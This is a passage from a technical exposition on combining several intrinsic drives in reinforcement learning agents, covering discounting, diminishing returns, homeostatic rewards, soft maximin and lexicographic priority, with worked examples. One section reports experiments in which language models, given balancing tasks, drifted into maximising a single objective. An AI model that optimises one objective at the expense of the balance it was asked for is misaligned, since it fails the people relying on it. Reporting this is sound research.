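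The larger problem is that the agent's preferences at the first step determine everything it does later, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. After five steps, curiosity's weight is about a nineteenth of mastery's, and it continues to fall towards zero. The fix therefore replaces permanent exploration with almost permanent practice, and mastery, which has the longer time horizon, dominates even though the initial weights were equal.

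Pitis suggested two compromises. One is to reset the weights every $N$ steps, which in this example makes the agent explore once in each period. The other, historical discounting, moves each weight part of the way back to its initial value $w_i^0$ at every step:

$$w_i \leftarrow \eta\, w_i \,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i^0$$

The parameter $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how long past preferences matter. In the example, exploring beats practising whenever curiosity's weight is above 0.6. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weight never falls below 0.69, so the agent explores forever. With $\eta = 0.95$, it falls to 0.58 after one step and settles at about 0.11, so the agent explores once and then practises. A discovery worth 3 units would still interrupt practice at any time, whereas under the original repair it would not do so after the first four steps.

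Pitis also tried historical discounting on an agent whose preferences changed over the first 10 steps, until it valued an occasional step of play. With $\eta = 1$, the agent played once and then worked forever, which was worth 3.200 by its initial preferences. With $\eta = 0.98$, it played once, worked for 50 steps and then played every 10 steps, which was worth 3.198. Adding the occasional play that the later preferences favoured lowered the value by only 0.002, because an agent that discounts the future gives very little weight to what happens 50 steps away.

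## Diminishing returns and set points

Historical discounting changes a drive's weight as time passes, regardless of what the agent has done. A designer can instead let the value of a reward depend on how much of it the agent already has. With diminishing returns, each additional unit of reward is worth less than the one before, but never nothing. A set point is a level at which a drive stops rewarding the agent, and going past it may reduce the agent's reward.

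### The ten hours again

The reward vector in the ten-hour example is $(3e, 2p, c)$. Suppose the agent adds the square roots of the three totals:

$$\sqrt{3e} + \sqrt{2p} + \sqrt{c}, \qquad e + p + c = 10$$

The first hour of exploring is worth 1.73, the first hour of practice 1.41 and the first hour of company 1. A second hour of exploring is worth only 0.72, so an agent that chooses hour by hour tries all three activities before it repeats one. The best plan is 5 hours of exploring, 3.33 of practice and 1.67 of company, because a little more time is then worth the same in every activity.

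With logarithms, the sum is $\ln 3e + \ln 2p + \ln c$, which equals $\ln 6 + \ln e + \ln p + \ln c$. The yields appear only in the constant $\ln 6$, which doesn't affect the choice, so each activity gets 3.33 hours whatever the units. A third rule, maximin, maximises the smallest of the three returns. Its best plan makes the returns equal, so company gets the most hours because it has the lowest yield.

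| Rule | Hours (exploring, practice, company) | Returns (curiosity, mastery, social) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 5, 3.33, 1.67 | 15, 6.67, 1.67 |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 10, 6.67, 3.33 |
| Maximin | 1.82, 2.73, 5.45 | 5.45, 5.45, 5.45 |

These plans are also stable. With square roots, a 1% change in the yield of exploring reallocates only about a minute and a half. In a weighted sum with the drives on the same scale, the same change could reallocate all 10 hours.

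All four rules belong to one family, in which the agent maximises the sum of $x_i^{1-a}/(1-a)$ over the returns $x_i$. Setting $a = 0$ gives the plain sum, and $a = 0.5$ gives the sum of square roots. The limit as $a$ approaches 1 corresponds to the sum of logarithms, and the limit as $a$ approaches infinity corresponds to maximin. For any $a$ above 0, the best amount of time to spend on an activity with yield $y$ is proportional to $y^{(1-a)/a}$, so high-yield activities get more time than low-yield ones when $a$ is below 1 and less when it is above 1.

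The square-root and logarithmic rules are still sums, but of transformed totals, so Harsanyi's theorem is no argument against them. If curiosity's utility for a lifetime is the square root of its total reward, a sum of such utilities satisfies all his premises. Maximin doesn't satisfy them, since no sum of separate terms reproduces it. The transformation can also rank first a compromise that no weighted sum of the raw totals would. Among the explorer, company and commuter policies, with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the sums of square roots are 3.16, 3.16 and 4, so the commuter policy wins.

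Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, programmers often use $\ln(1 + x)$ instead, but the best plan then depends on the units of reward, which it does not with a plain logarithm. With the original yields, the plan is similar, at 3.6, 3.4 and 2.9 hours. If the program records the same rewards in units 100 times larger, so that an hour of exploring counts as 0.03, the curve is almost straight over the whole range, and the best plan is again 10 hours of exploring.

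### Transforming totals or steps

If a programmer applies the square root to each hour's reward instead of the total, returns don't diminish. Every hour of exploring is worth 1.73, every hour of practice 1.41 and every hour of company 1, so the agent explores for all 10 hours. To get diminishing returns, the program must reward each hour with the increase in the square root of the total (1.73, 0.72 and 0.55 for the first three hours of exploring), and the agent's state must include its running totals.

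Transforming action values has a similar problem, because an action value counts only future rewards. Suppose an agent with 10 hours replans every hour, ignores the rewards it has already received and always schedules exploring first. However many hours remain, the best plan includes some exploring, so the agent explores now, puts off everything else and ends up exploring for all 10 hours.

Totals that only grow also work better for short tasks than for long-running agents. An agent that explored a great deal early on would then favor its other drives for years. If the total decays over time, curiosity returns, as hunger does some hours after a meal.

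### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

Homeostasis is the process by which animals keep internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, near their set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a reward from it. They write the animal's internal state as a list of variables $h_i$ with set points $h_i^*$, and measure its overall distance from the set points with what they call the drive function:

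$$D(H_t) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents matter most when $n > m > 1$. If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and only one variable is away from its set point, 3 units below it, the distance is the square of the deficit. Successive units of the missing resource therefore give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fourth unit overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −1.

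Suppose an agent has deficits of 3 for curiosity, 2 for company and 1 for mastery. Its distance is $\sqrt{81 + 16 + 1}$, or 9.90. One unit of curiosity reduces this by 4.15, one unit of company by 0.79 and one unit of mastery by 0.05. The agent therefore earns by far the most reward for reducing its largest deficit, and earns less per unit as that deficit shrinks. With both exponents equal to 1, each unit would earn 1, and the agent would have no reason to reduce the largest deficit first.

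Because of the same exponents, one deficit reduces the reward for filling another. If company were the only deficit, the first unit of it would bring a reward of 3 instead of 0.79. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal evidence for this pattern, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and calcium deprivation reducing the appetite for phosphorus. Their function also makes the agent averse to risk, because it penalises one large deviation more than several small ones.

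They proved that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of distances, provided that the agent discounts the future. In discrete steps, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

The starting distance is fixed, so the agent can raise the total only by keeping later distances small. Without discounting, however, the rewards over a finite life add up to the first distance minus the last. So an agent that nearly starved and then recovered would earn as much as one that stayed well fed, because the reward for recovering would cancel the earlier loss.

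### Needs that grow back

In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an agent could reach its set points once and then do nothing. The paper lets the state drift continuously, so the agent has to keep regulating it. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in a square world with two hidden resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent could walk, run, consume or rest, and it grew tired. The paper reports that the agent learned to regulate its internal state.

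Drift strongly affects how an agent with several drives divides its time. Suppose satisfaction falls by 0.9 units an hour for curiosity, 0.6 for mastery and 0.3 for company. At the yields in the ten-hour example, holding each level steady takes 30% of the agent's time, which leaves 10% free. The decay rates then determine how the agent divides its time, and the exponents matter mainly when levels are below their set points. If the three shares added up to more than 100%, no policy could hold every drive at its set point, and the exponents would determine which drives fell short.

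In such a shortage, the agent spreads the loss across the drives. Suppose the set points for the 10 hours are 12 units of curiosity, 8 of mastery and 4 of company. Reaching each set point takes 4 hours, so the agent is 2 hours short. Minimising the final distance with $n = 4$ leaves deficits of 0.85, 0.98 and 1.23 units, and every drive reaches at least two-thirds of its set point.

George Konidaris and Andrew Barto used drives of this kind in 2006, with explicit priorities. As Laurencon and colleagues describe it, each drive's satisfaction ranged from 0 to 1, and the reward was the sum of these levels, weighted by priorities that changed over time. The priorities were higher for resources that were hard to reach. If the drive for company has a priority of 0.8 and curiosity has 0.2, raising the satisfaction of company by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the reward, while the same rise for curiosity adds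 0.02. Variety therefore depends on the priorities changing.

Laurencon and colleagues (2024) object that animals work out their priorities from their internal state, without anyone supplying them. This objection is mild for a designer of artificial drives, whose job includes supplying priorities. But the designer must then choose weights again, a problem the drive function partly avoids by deriving urgency from the size of each deficit.

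### Soft maximin

Strict maximin considers only the drive that is doing worst, which can paralyse an agent with many objectives. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on every objective and any action has a 10% chance of harming each of 20 objectives, independently. About 88% of actions then harm at least one, and an agent that judges each action by its worst effect rejects them all. In 2021, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, proposed a compromise between maximin and a plain sum. Their most successful function treats gains and losses differently:

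$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent applies $f$ to its action value for each objective, adds the results and chooses the action with the highest total. The paper sets the scale parameter $c$ to 1. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective then requires a gain of about 4.6 on another. A loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. Gains elsewhere can therefore make up for small losses, but a larger loss works almost like a veto on the action.

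They tested it in four small grid worlds with one reward for completing a task and another that penalised side effects, such as dropping bottles or leaving doors open. They mainly compared it with a method that gives the side-effect penalty priority up to a threshold. To see how much the rewards' scales mattered, they multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison used their scores during 5,000 training episodes.

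| Breakable bottles task | Soft maximin | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Task reward × 100 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| Side-effect penalty × 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 |

The logarithm compresses large gains, which explains the second row, and the exponential greatly magnifies losses, which probably explains the third. Smith and colleagues note that they designed the functions for values mostly between −3 and 3, while some penalties in these worlds were far larger. No method was clearly best across the four worlds, although soft maximin was near the top in more versions than any other. When drives are combined, a curve can thus remove the sensitivity to scale on one side of zero and make it much worse on the other. Novelty and information gain are never negative, so an agent with only those drives would use just the logarithmic half.

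### Benchmarks for balance

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, presents grid worlds that require agents to handle both set points and diminishing returns. Food and drink have set points, with penalties for too little and too much, and eating doesn't make up for thirst. Gold and silver have no upper limit but can have diminishing returns, so an agent scores well only if it collects both. He uses a distinction from economics to explain when adding works. A plain sum suits perfect substitutes, where one good can replace another at a fixed rate. Maximin suits perfect complements, such as left and right shoes, where more of one is almost useless without more of the other. The curved functions suit goods between these extremes.

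In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) turned the same ideas into text-only tasks for language models. They tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 10 trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model read the history of its actions and rewards and replied with a number for each objective. The history listed a separate reward for each objective and no total.

One task had two internal levels, each with a set point. Each level changed at random by between −5 and 3 per step, so it fell by 1 on average unless the model topped it up. The model was penalized when a level was more than 10 units from its set point. In another task, the model divided at most 10 units per step between two objectives, whose totals started at 110 and 120. The reward for each objective was the increase in the base-1.01 logarithm of its total, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance.

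Neglecting an objective led to large losses in this second task. A model that put all 10 units into the first objective at every step would earn 8.7 at the start but only 0.9 by the end, when switching objectives would earn 8.0. By then, the imbalance penalty would be close to 500 per step.

Even so, both models often behaved well for tens of steps and then drifted into maximising one objective. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, reports that both managed a single set point with little trouble. With two set points, they often overshot one and sometimes neglected the other. In the task with diminishing returns, they frequently neglected one objective completely, although an explicit hint about balancing helped a lot.

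This is behavioural dominance under an objective that rewards balance, but it isn't evidence against the objective itself, because the models saw the rewards in their prompts and weren't trained to maximise them. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that earlier training with linearly combined rewards may have given the models a tendency to maximise a single objective, or that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, which would produce similar behaviour without any preference between objectives. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers identified the failures partly by reading the logs by hand.

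### Does curiosity have a set point?

The analogy with hunger is weaker for curiosity. Eating too much disrupts the energy balance that hunger helps maintain, but learning too much doesn't obviously undermine the purpose of curiosity. Pihlakas reserves set points for needs with a natural upper limit and diminishing returns for open-ended goals. By that test, rewards for an agent's total knowledge should have diminishing returns. Its rate of learning might still have a set point, for example if new experiences arrive faster than its model can absorb them.

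Fading information gain can resemble satiation, but the reward rises again as soon as the agent enters a new building, whereas a sated drive would stay low until the appetite returned. Relying on this fading therefore balances the drives only in environments that the agent can learn completely.

Satiation limits the noisy TV problem by leaving time for the other drives, but it doesn't direct curiosity toward anything more useful. An agent that seeks surprise and has a set point would watch the random images until its curiosity was satisfied, then turn to practice or social contact. Each time its curiosity returned, it would go back to the television, because that would still be the easiest source of surprise.

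### Who chooses the curve?

Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents as tuned by evolution for the survival of the species. A designer has to choose them or search for them, and they matter as much as the weights did. Between $a = 0$ and very large $a$, the time for company in the ten-hour example ranges from none to 5.45 hours. Only the logarithm removes the dependence on units, and it does so by fixing the share of time each drive gets. If the designer gives the three logarithms weights of 2, 1 and 1, the agent spends 5, 2.5 and 2.5 hours. The weights are then shares of time, which makes them much easier to choose, at least when yields are constant and no activity serves two drives.

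Research on people offers some support for concave reward functions in general, meaning functions that flatten as they rise. In 2006, the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec reported that people who felt similar levels of satisfaction for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others) had higher well-being than people with the same total but larger differences between the three needs. A sum of concave functions predicts this. For example, satisfaction levels of 4, 4 and 4 have the same total as 9, 2 and 1, but the sums of their square roots are 6 and 5.41.

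A designer can't use the finding to choose a curve, because logarithms and maximin predict effects in the same direction and questionnaire points have no natural unit. The needs also only partly match the drives. Competence is close to mastery and relatedness is close to a social drive, but autonomy is different from curiosity.

### A need that can never be met

Satiation makes room for other drives only if the agent can reach it. Suppose the social drive becomes hard to satisfy because most of the agent's companions have left, and the yield of company falls from 1 per hour to 0.1 or zero.

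| Rule | Hours of company at a yield of 1 | At 0.1 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.33 | 3.33 | every plan scores minus infinity |
| Maximin | 5.45 | 9.23 | every plan scores 0 |

Under maximin, the agent spends most of its time on the drive that is hardest to satisfy, here over nine hours on company for less than one unit of return. If company yields nothing, all plans tie. Breaking ties by the second-smallest return would solve that case, giving 4 hours of exploring and 6 of practice, but it wouldn't help at a yield of 0.1. Square roots have the opposite weakness, since the agent spends almost no time on a drive once it becomes hard to satisfy.

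The homeostatic reward can behave like maximin. Suppose the social deficit is stuck near 10 and the curiosity deficit is 2, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ as before. Halving the curiosity deficit earns 0.07. Reducing the social deficit by 1%, from 10 to 9.9, earns 1.99, or about 27 times as much. An agent that can make slight progress on a need it cannot satisfy may therefore spend nearly all its time on that need. The danger is smaller if nothing the agent does affects the social deficit. The rewards for curiosity and mastery shrink, but either can still outrank the other, and the agent continues to serve both as long as the learning algorithm can detect such small differences.

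A designer can limit the damage by capping each deficit, for example by counting anything above 4 as 4. Reducing a deficit from 10 to 9.9 then brings no reward, so the agent turns to needs it can meet. However, an agent that could recover from a deficit of 10 through a long effort also gets no reward until the deficit falls below 4. An agent that plans far enough ahead may still make the effort, but a short-sighted one will not seek company even after its companions return.

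## Strict priority between drives

Under strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the drives and the agent compares two options on the top drive first. It considers the second drive only if the options tie on the first, and the third only if they tie on both. No gain for a lower drive can therefore make up for a loss to a higher one, whereas most of the rules so far allow this if the gain is large enough. The term "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only among words with the same first letter.

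If $u$ and $v$ are reward vectors listed from the highest drive to the lowest, then $u$ ranks above $v$ when, for some $k$,

$$u_1 = v_1,\ \ldots,\ u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \quad \text{and} \quad u_k > v_k$$

Suppose an agent puts company first, mastery second and curiosity third. It then prefers rewards of (5, 0, 0) to (4.99, 20, 30), because 5 is greater than 4.99 and later entries count only when the earlier ones are equal.

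With strict priority, the designer deliberately chooses which drive dominates. If the social drive comes first, an agent with 10 hours spends all of them in company. Only that plan reaches 10 units of company, so there is no tie for mastery or curiosity to break. Likewise, putting mastery first gives 10 hours of practice, and putting curiosity first gives 10 hours of exploring. These are the same corner solutions that the weighted sum produces.

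The rule is more useful if the agent counts a drive's return only up to a threshold, so that returns above it tie. With thresholds of 2 units for company and 6 for mastery, the agent compares plans first on $\min(c, 2)$, then on $\min(2p, 6)$, then on $3e$. The best plan is 2 hours of company, 3 of practice and 5 of exploring, with returns of 2, 6 and 15. Curiosity ranks last but gets half the time, because it has no threshold and gets all the hours left after the other two drives reach theirs.

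The alternative to a threshold is slack, an allowed shortfall from the best achievable return. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a journey. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" sets a slack. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define slack by narrowing the set of policies one drive at a time:

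$$\Pi_{i+1} = \left\{\pi \in \Pi_i : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\right\}$$

Here $\Pi_i$ is the set of policies still allowed, $J_i$ is the return for the next drive in the ranking and $\epsilon_i$ is its slack. In the ten-hour example, slacks of 8 for company and 10 for mastery give the same plan as the thresholds. The agent can get at most 10 units of company, so with a slack of 8 it needs only 2. It can get at most 16 units of mastery in the remaining 8 hours, so with a slack of 10 it needs only 6.

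### Why no single number represents the order

In 1954, the economist Gerard Debreu showed that when returns can take any value in a range, no real-valued utility function represents a lexicographic ordering. Suppose such a function $u(x, y)$ existed, where company $x$ takes priority over curiosity $y$ and both range from 0 to 10. For each $x$, $u(x, 10)$ must be greater than $u(x, 0)$, so there is an interval between them. Intervals for different values of $x$ can't overlap, because any extra company outweighs all the curiosity. Every interval contains a fraction, so each value of $x$ would have a fraction of its own. But there aren't enough fractions for this, because a numbered list can include all the fractions but not all the real numbers between 0 and 10, so the function can't exist.

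The proof depends on the rewards taking a continuum of values. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a paper on planning robot movements, notes that a single number can capture the order when costs are whole numbers. For example, if the rewards for company ($x$) and curiosity ($y$) are whole numbers and $y$ never exceeds 10, then $11x + y$ ranks every pair correctly.

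In expected utility theory, strict priority violates only one of the four standard axioms, continuity. Take three options with (company, curiosity) returns of (5, 10), (5, 5) and (4, 10). The agent ranks them in that order, but no lottery between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Any chance of the third lowers average company below 5, which makes the lottery worse than the second. Without that chance, the lottery is just the first option, which is better. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can always be represented by a utility that is a list of numbers, compared lexicographically.

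Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to rewards that arrive step by step. They also proved that in a finite environment with discounting, strict priority without thresholds always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as a scalar reward does. If thresholds are added, the only optimal policy may be one that randomises, as with any required minimum.

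### How large a weight imitates strict priority

A weighted sum can produce the same behaviour as strict priority if the top weight is large enough. Suppose policies that differ on the top drive differ by at least $d$, and the weighted return from all the other drives spans at most $R$. Let policy A be better than policy B on the top drive. With a top weight of $W$, A gains at least $Wd$ there and loses at most $R$ elsewhere, so it wins whenever

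$$W > \frac{R}{d}$$

If two policies earn the same reward on the top drive, those rewards cancel in the comparison, and the policies' ranking depends on the other drives. With more than two drives, the designer repeats the calculation, starting from the lowest-ranked drive and working up.

An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference $d$ between their scores on the top drive. Some deterministic policy always maximises a weighted sum of the drives, so weights based on $d$ are enough to make the sum's best policy also best under strict priority. These weights can still rank other policies wrongly, because two randomised policies can differ on the top drive by arbitrarily little.

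The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. In the ten-hour example with whole hours, $d$ is 1 and $R$ is 30, so the condition gives a weight above 30. Any weight above 3 would work, because an hour of company never reduces curiosity by more than 3 units. But a designer who doesn't know the environment in advance can't assume that a smaller weight will be enough. With $d = 0.01$ and $R = 100$, the weight must be above 10,000 to be safe.

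Such a large weight makes the lower drives' rewards hard to detect in the learning signal. If company and curiosity rewards are independent and vary equally before weighting, a weight of 10,000 on company leaves curiosity with about one part in 100 million of the total variance. Rounding can also erase small differences in curiosity. A company return of 100 becomes 1,000,000 after weighting, and near that value, the 32-bit numbers that most neural networks use are about 0.06 apart. So although a large weight makes the right behavior optimal in theory, the agent has little chance of learning the part of that behavior that serves the lower drives. Algorithms for strict priority avoid this by keeping a separate estimate for each drive.

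### Filtering actions

Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári introduced the first of these algorithms in 1998. As Tercan and Prabhu describe it, thresholded Q-learning estimates each action's value for each drive and caps that value at the drive's threshold. The agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value for the top drive, then the best of these for the second drive, and so on. The last drive has no threshold, so the agent chooses the remaining action with the highest uncapped value for that drive.

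The value-based method of Skalse and colleagues replaces the threshold with a tolerance $\tau$. At each level, the agent keeps every action whose estimated value is within $\tau$ of the best remaining action's. The tolerance has to be above zero because learned estimates almost never tie exactly. With zero tolerance, random errors in the top drive's estimates would decide nearly every choice, and the lower drives would have almost no effect.

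They proved that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
- Learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions.

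As printed, the last condition also rules out exact ties. A lower drive matters only when there is an exact tie, so they presumably mean the smallest non-zero difference. They call the condition "quite strong" because one generally can't know that difference in advance.

For any tolerance $\tau$, the top two drives are still guaranteed to end up within $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ of their lexicographically optimal returns, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A tolerance of 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99 allows each of them a total loss of up to 1. The third drive and those below it have no such guarantee, because a tolerance that lets in a slightly worse action for the top drive may let in one that is good for the second drive and terrible for the third. If an agent ranks company first, mastery second and curiosity third, the guarantee does not cover curiosity.

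### Why action values fail with thresholds

A designer who wants lower drives to do more than break ties needs generous thresholds or slack, which cause the problem that Tercan and Prabhu analyse. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This assumes that the agent will take that best action. An agent with slack often takes a worse one to earn more reward from a lower drive, so its action values are calculated for behaviour it won't follow.

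Their example is a small maze, restated here with drives. A companion waits two steps ahead, but the direct route crosses an unpleasant tile. A four-step detour avoids it. The social drive has priority and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the companion, while the lower-priority drive is to avoid the tile. The obvious best plan is the detour.

With a threshold of 1 and discounting, only the final step into the companion's square reaches the threshold. Everywhere else, the agent takes the fastest route there, which crosses the tile. Without discounting, every action that leaves the companion reachable is worth 1, so the agent never has to go.

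Slack doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the agent needs a slack of at least 0.171 to accept the detour. At the last corner, stepping to the companion is worth 1 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9, so a slack of 0.1 or more makes waiting acceptable, and the agent may wait forever. A single slack can allow the detour and rule out waiting only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, far lower than designers normally use.

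Tercan and Prabhu tried learning from the actions the agent actually takes, but the policy then kept oscillating. They also credit Peter Vamplew and his co-workers with finding in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning fails when the top drive earns rewards along the way. As with diminishing returns, this happens because action values count only future rewards, so the agent's state has to include its running totals of reward.

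These results are consistent with the theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues that acting greedily on action values is optimal, because their agent has no thresholds and so never accepts a worse action for a higher drive. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem similarly in their convergence proof, by making the tolerance so small that only exactly tied actions are treated as equal. The thresholds that stop a top drive from taking all 10 hours also make the usual learning methods unreliable.

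### Changing the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods are a natural alternative because they don't need the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour. The policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues improves the policy for the top drive first, then for the second drive while keeping the top drive's performance within a small tolerance of the level it reached. Each higher drive has a multiplier that rises when that drive's performance falls below this level. In effect, the program follows a weighted sum of the drives' gradients and keeps changing the weights to enforce the ranking. It can optimise all the drives at once by adjusting lower ones more slowly. The method inherits whatever convergence guarantee the underlying algorithm has.

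They tested their methods in three environments, running each algorithm ten times. The top objective was to minimise a safety cost, and the second was to earn task reward. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on 10% of steps, the value-based method was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-based versions were about as safe as most of the rival methods and earned the most reward. In a driving environment with a busy intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. Their agents still learned to reach the destination more often, so the lower objective could improve even when the top one was too hard to improve.

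Tercan and Prabhu's method works on the highest-ranked drive that is still below its threshold. It projects that drive's gradient so that the update doesn't harm the drives above it, much as Munn and colleagues do with conflicting robot rewards. Unlike them, Tercan and Prabhu add a safety margin by requiring the update to be within $90° - \Delta$ of a higher drive's gradient. They do this because an infinitely small step at right angles to that gradient leaves the higher drive unchanged, but a real step on a curved surface can still lower it.

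In the earlier example, mastery's gradient was (1, 0), and ordinary projection changed curiosity's gradient from (−1, 1) to (0, 1). With $\Delta = 10°$, the result is about (0.14, 0.80), so the agent practises slightly better while it learns to explore.

The method can solve mazes in which thresholded Q-learning fails, but it does not do so reliably. In one maze, avoiding bad tiles had priority over saving time, and 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In another, reaching the goal had priority over avoiding bad tiles, and only 4 of 10 runs did. In a third test, with six objectives, thresholded Q-learning and projection without a margin both failed, and the margin method succeeded only with a suitable $\Delta$.

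### Later methods

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to tune thresholds. It searches for the update closest to a lower drive's gradient that, to a first approximation, doesn't reduce the reward from any higher drive. At each update, it also picks a random cut-off in the ranking and ignores every drive below it, so the higher drives are regularly trained without the lower ones.

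The comparison with both earlier methods used a map with an obstacle and two goals. Staying on the map and avoiding the obstacle had priority over both goals. The table gives average returns over 10 runs, and the best possible return for avoiding the obstacle is 0.

| Method | Obstacle | Higher-ranked goal | Lower-ranked goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| Skalse and colleagues | −10 | 753 | 382 |
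| Qiu and colleagues, without random cut-offs | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| Qiu and colleagues, full method | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full method completed every task. The third row is the most instructive for combining drives, because the lower-ranked goal won by a wide margin under a rule meant to prevent that. Early in training, the agent spent most of its time near the lower-ranked goal and gathered little experience of the higher one. Its gradient estimates for the higher goal were therefore poor, and the program failed to protect that goal. A ranking works only as well as the agent can estimate how to satisfy each drive. The earlier methods may have done poorly partly because of their settings, since both depend on careful tuning.

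Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, move forward second and save energy third. Across five runs, its return for forward movement was 108, compared with 62 under an ordinary weighted sum, and its energy use was 16, compared with 27. Its return for staying upright, the top priority, was slightly lower, at 543 compared with 571, though the difference is within the spread between runs. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower return to the random cut-offs, which leave only part of the training for balance.

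*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) extends the idea to known environments. It filters actions one priority level at a time, with a small slack, and lets an objective depend on the worst single cost along a route instead of the total. For a social drive, that cost would be the agent's loneliness in its worst hour. To handle such an objective, the state must include the worst cost so far.

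Some rewards described as lexicographic do not enforce strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas and scores them on five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. Its "lexicographic" reward counts only the primary items if at least four of them are met, and all nine items otherwise. If each item scores 0 or 1, an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. Meeting one more primary item reduces the reward to 4, and an idea that meets all nine items earns only 5. The formula as printed can therefore penalise progress on the top priority. A designer can catch such errors by checking that the formula ranks a few example reward vectors in the intended order.

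### A top drive that is never satisfied

The main objection to strict priority is that a top drive that is never satisfied keeps all the others from affecting behaviour. This is certain to happen if the drive has no threshold and the agent can always make a little progress. Information gain can cause this problem because the reward shrinks towards zero but may never reach it. With curiosity on top, an agent would keep studying a nearly familiar room to gain a millionth of a bit, and would never act on its mastery or social drives.

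A threshold helps only if the agent can reach it. Suppose the yield of company again falls from 1 unit an hour to 0.1 or to zero. The table gives the hours of company, practice and exploring under four rules that all give the same hours at the original yield. The proportional rule requires at least 20% of the most company the agent could get, then 37.5% of the most mastery it could still get. The capped sum adds the returns from company, mastery and curiosity with weights of 5, 2 and 1, without strict priority, and counts company and mastery only up to their thresholds.

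| Rule | Yield of 1 | Yield of 0.1 | Yield of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 2 and 6 | 2, 3, 5 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 7 |
| Slacks of 8 and 10 | 2, 3, 5 | 0, 5, 5 | 0, 5, 5 |
| Proportional slack | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 0, 3.75, 6.25 |
| Capped sum | 2, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 7 | 0, 3, 7 |

With fixed thresholds, the agent spends all 10 hours on a social drive it has almost no hope of satisfying, but none on a completely hopeless one, because all plans then tie on that drive. With fixed slack, it stops seeking company as soon as company becomes scarce. Proportional slack keeps the shares of time steady, which is probably what most designers want from a social drive. It would be a poor choice for a charging drive, since a robot needs a certain amount of charge however slowly the battery fills.

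The capped sum is also worth trying before any special algorithm. It gives the intended split with small weights, since the caps mostly determine how the agent divides its time, and the agent doesn't spend time on a drive it can't satisfy. But the capped sum can't guarantee the order of priority. If the yield of exploring doubled, an hour of it would be worth 6, and the agent would explore for all 10 hours.

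### Maslow's hierarchy

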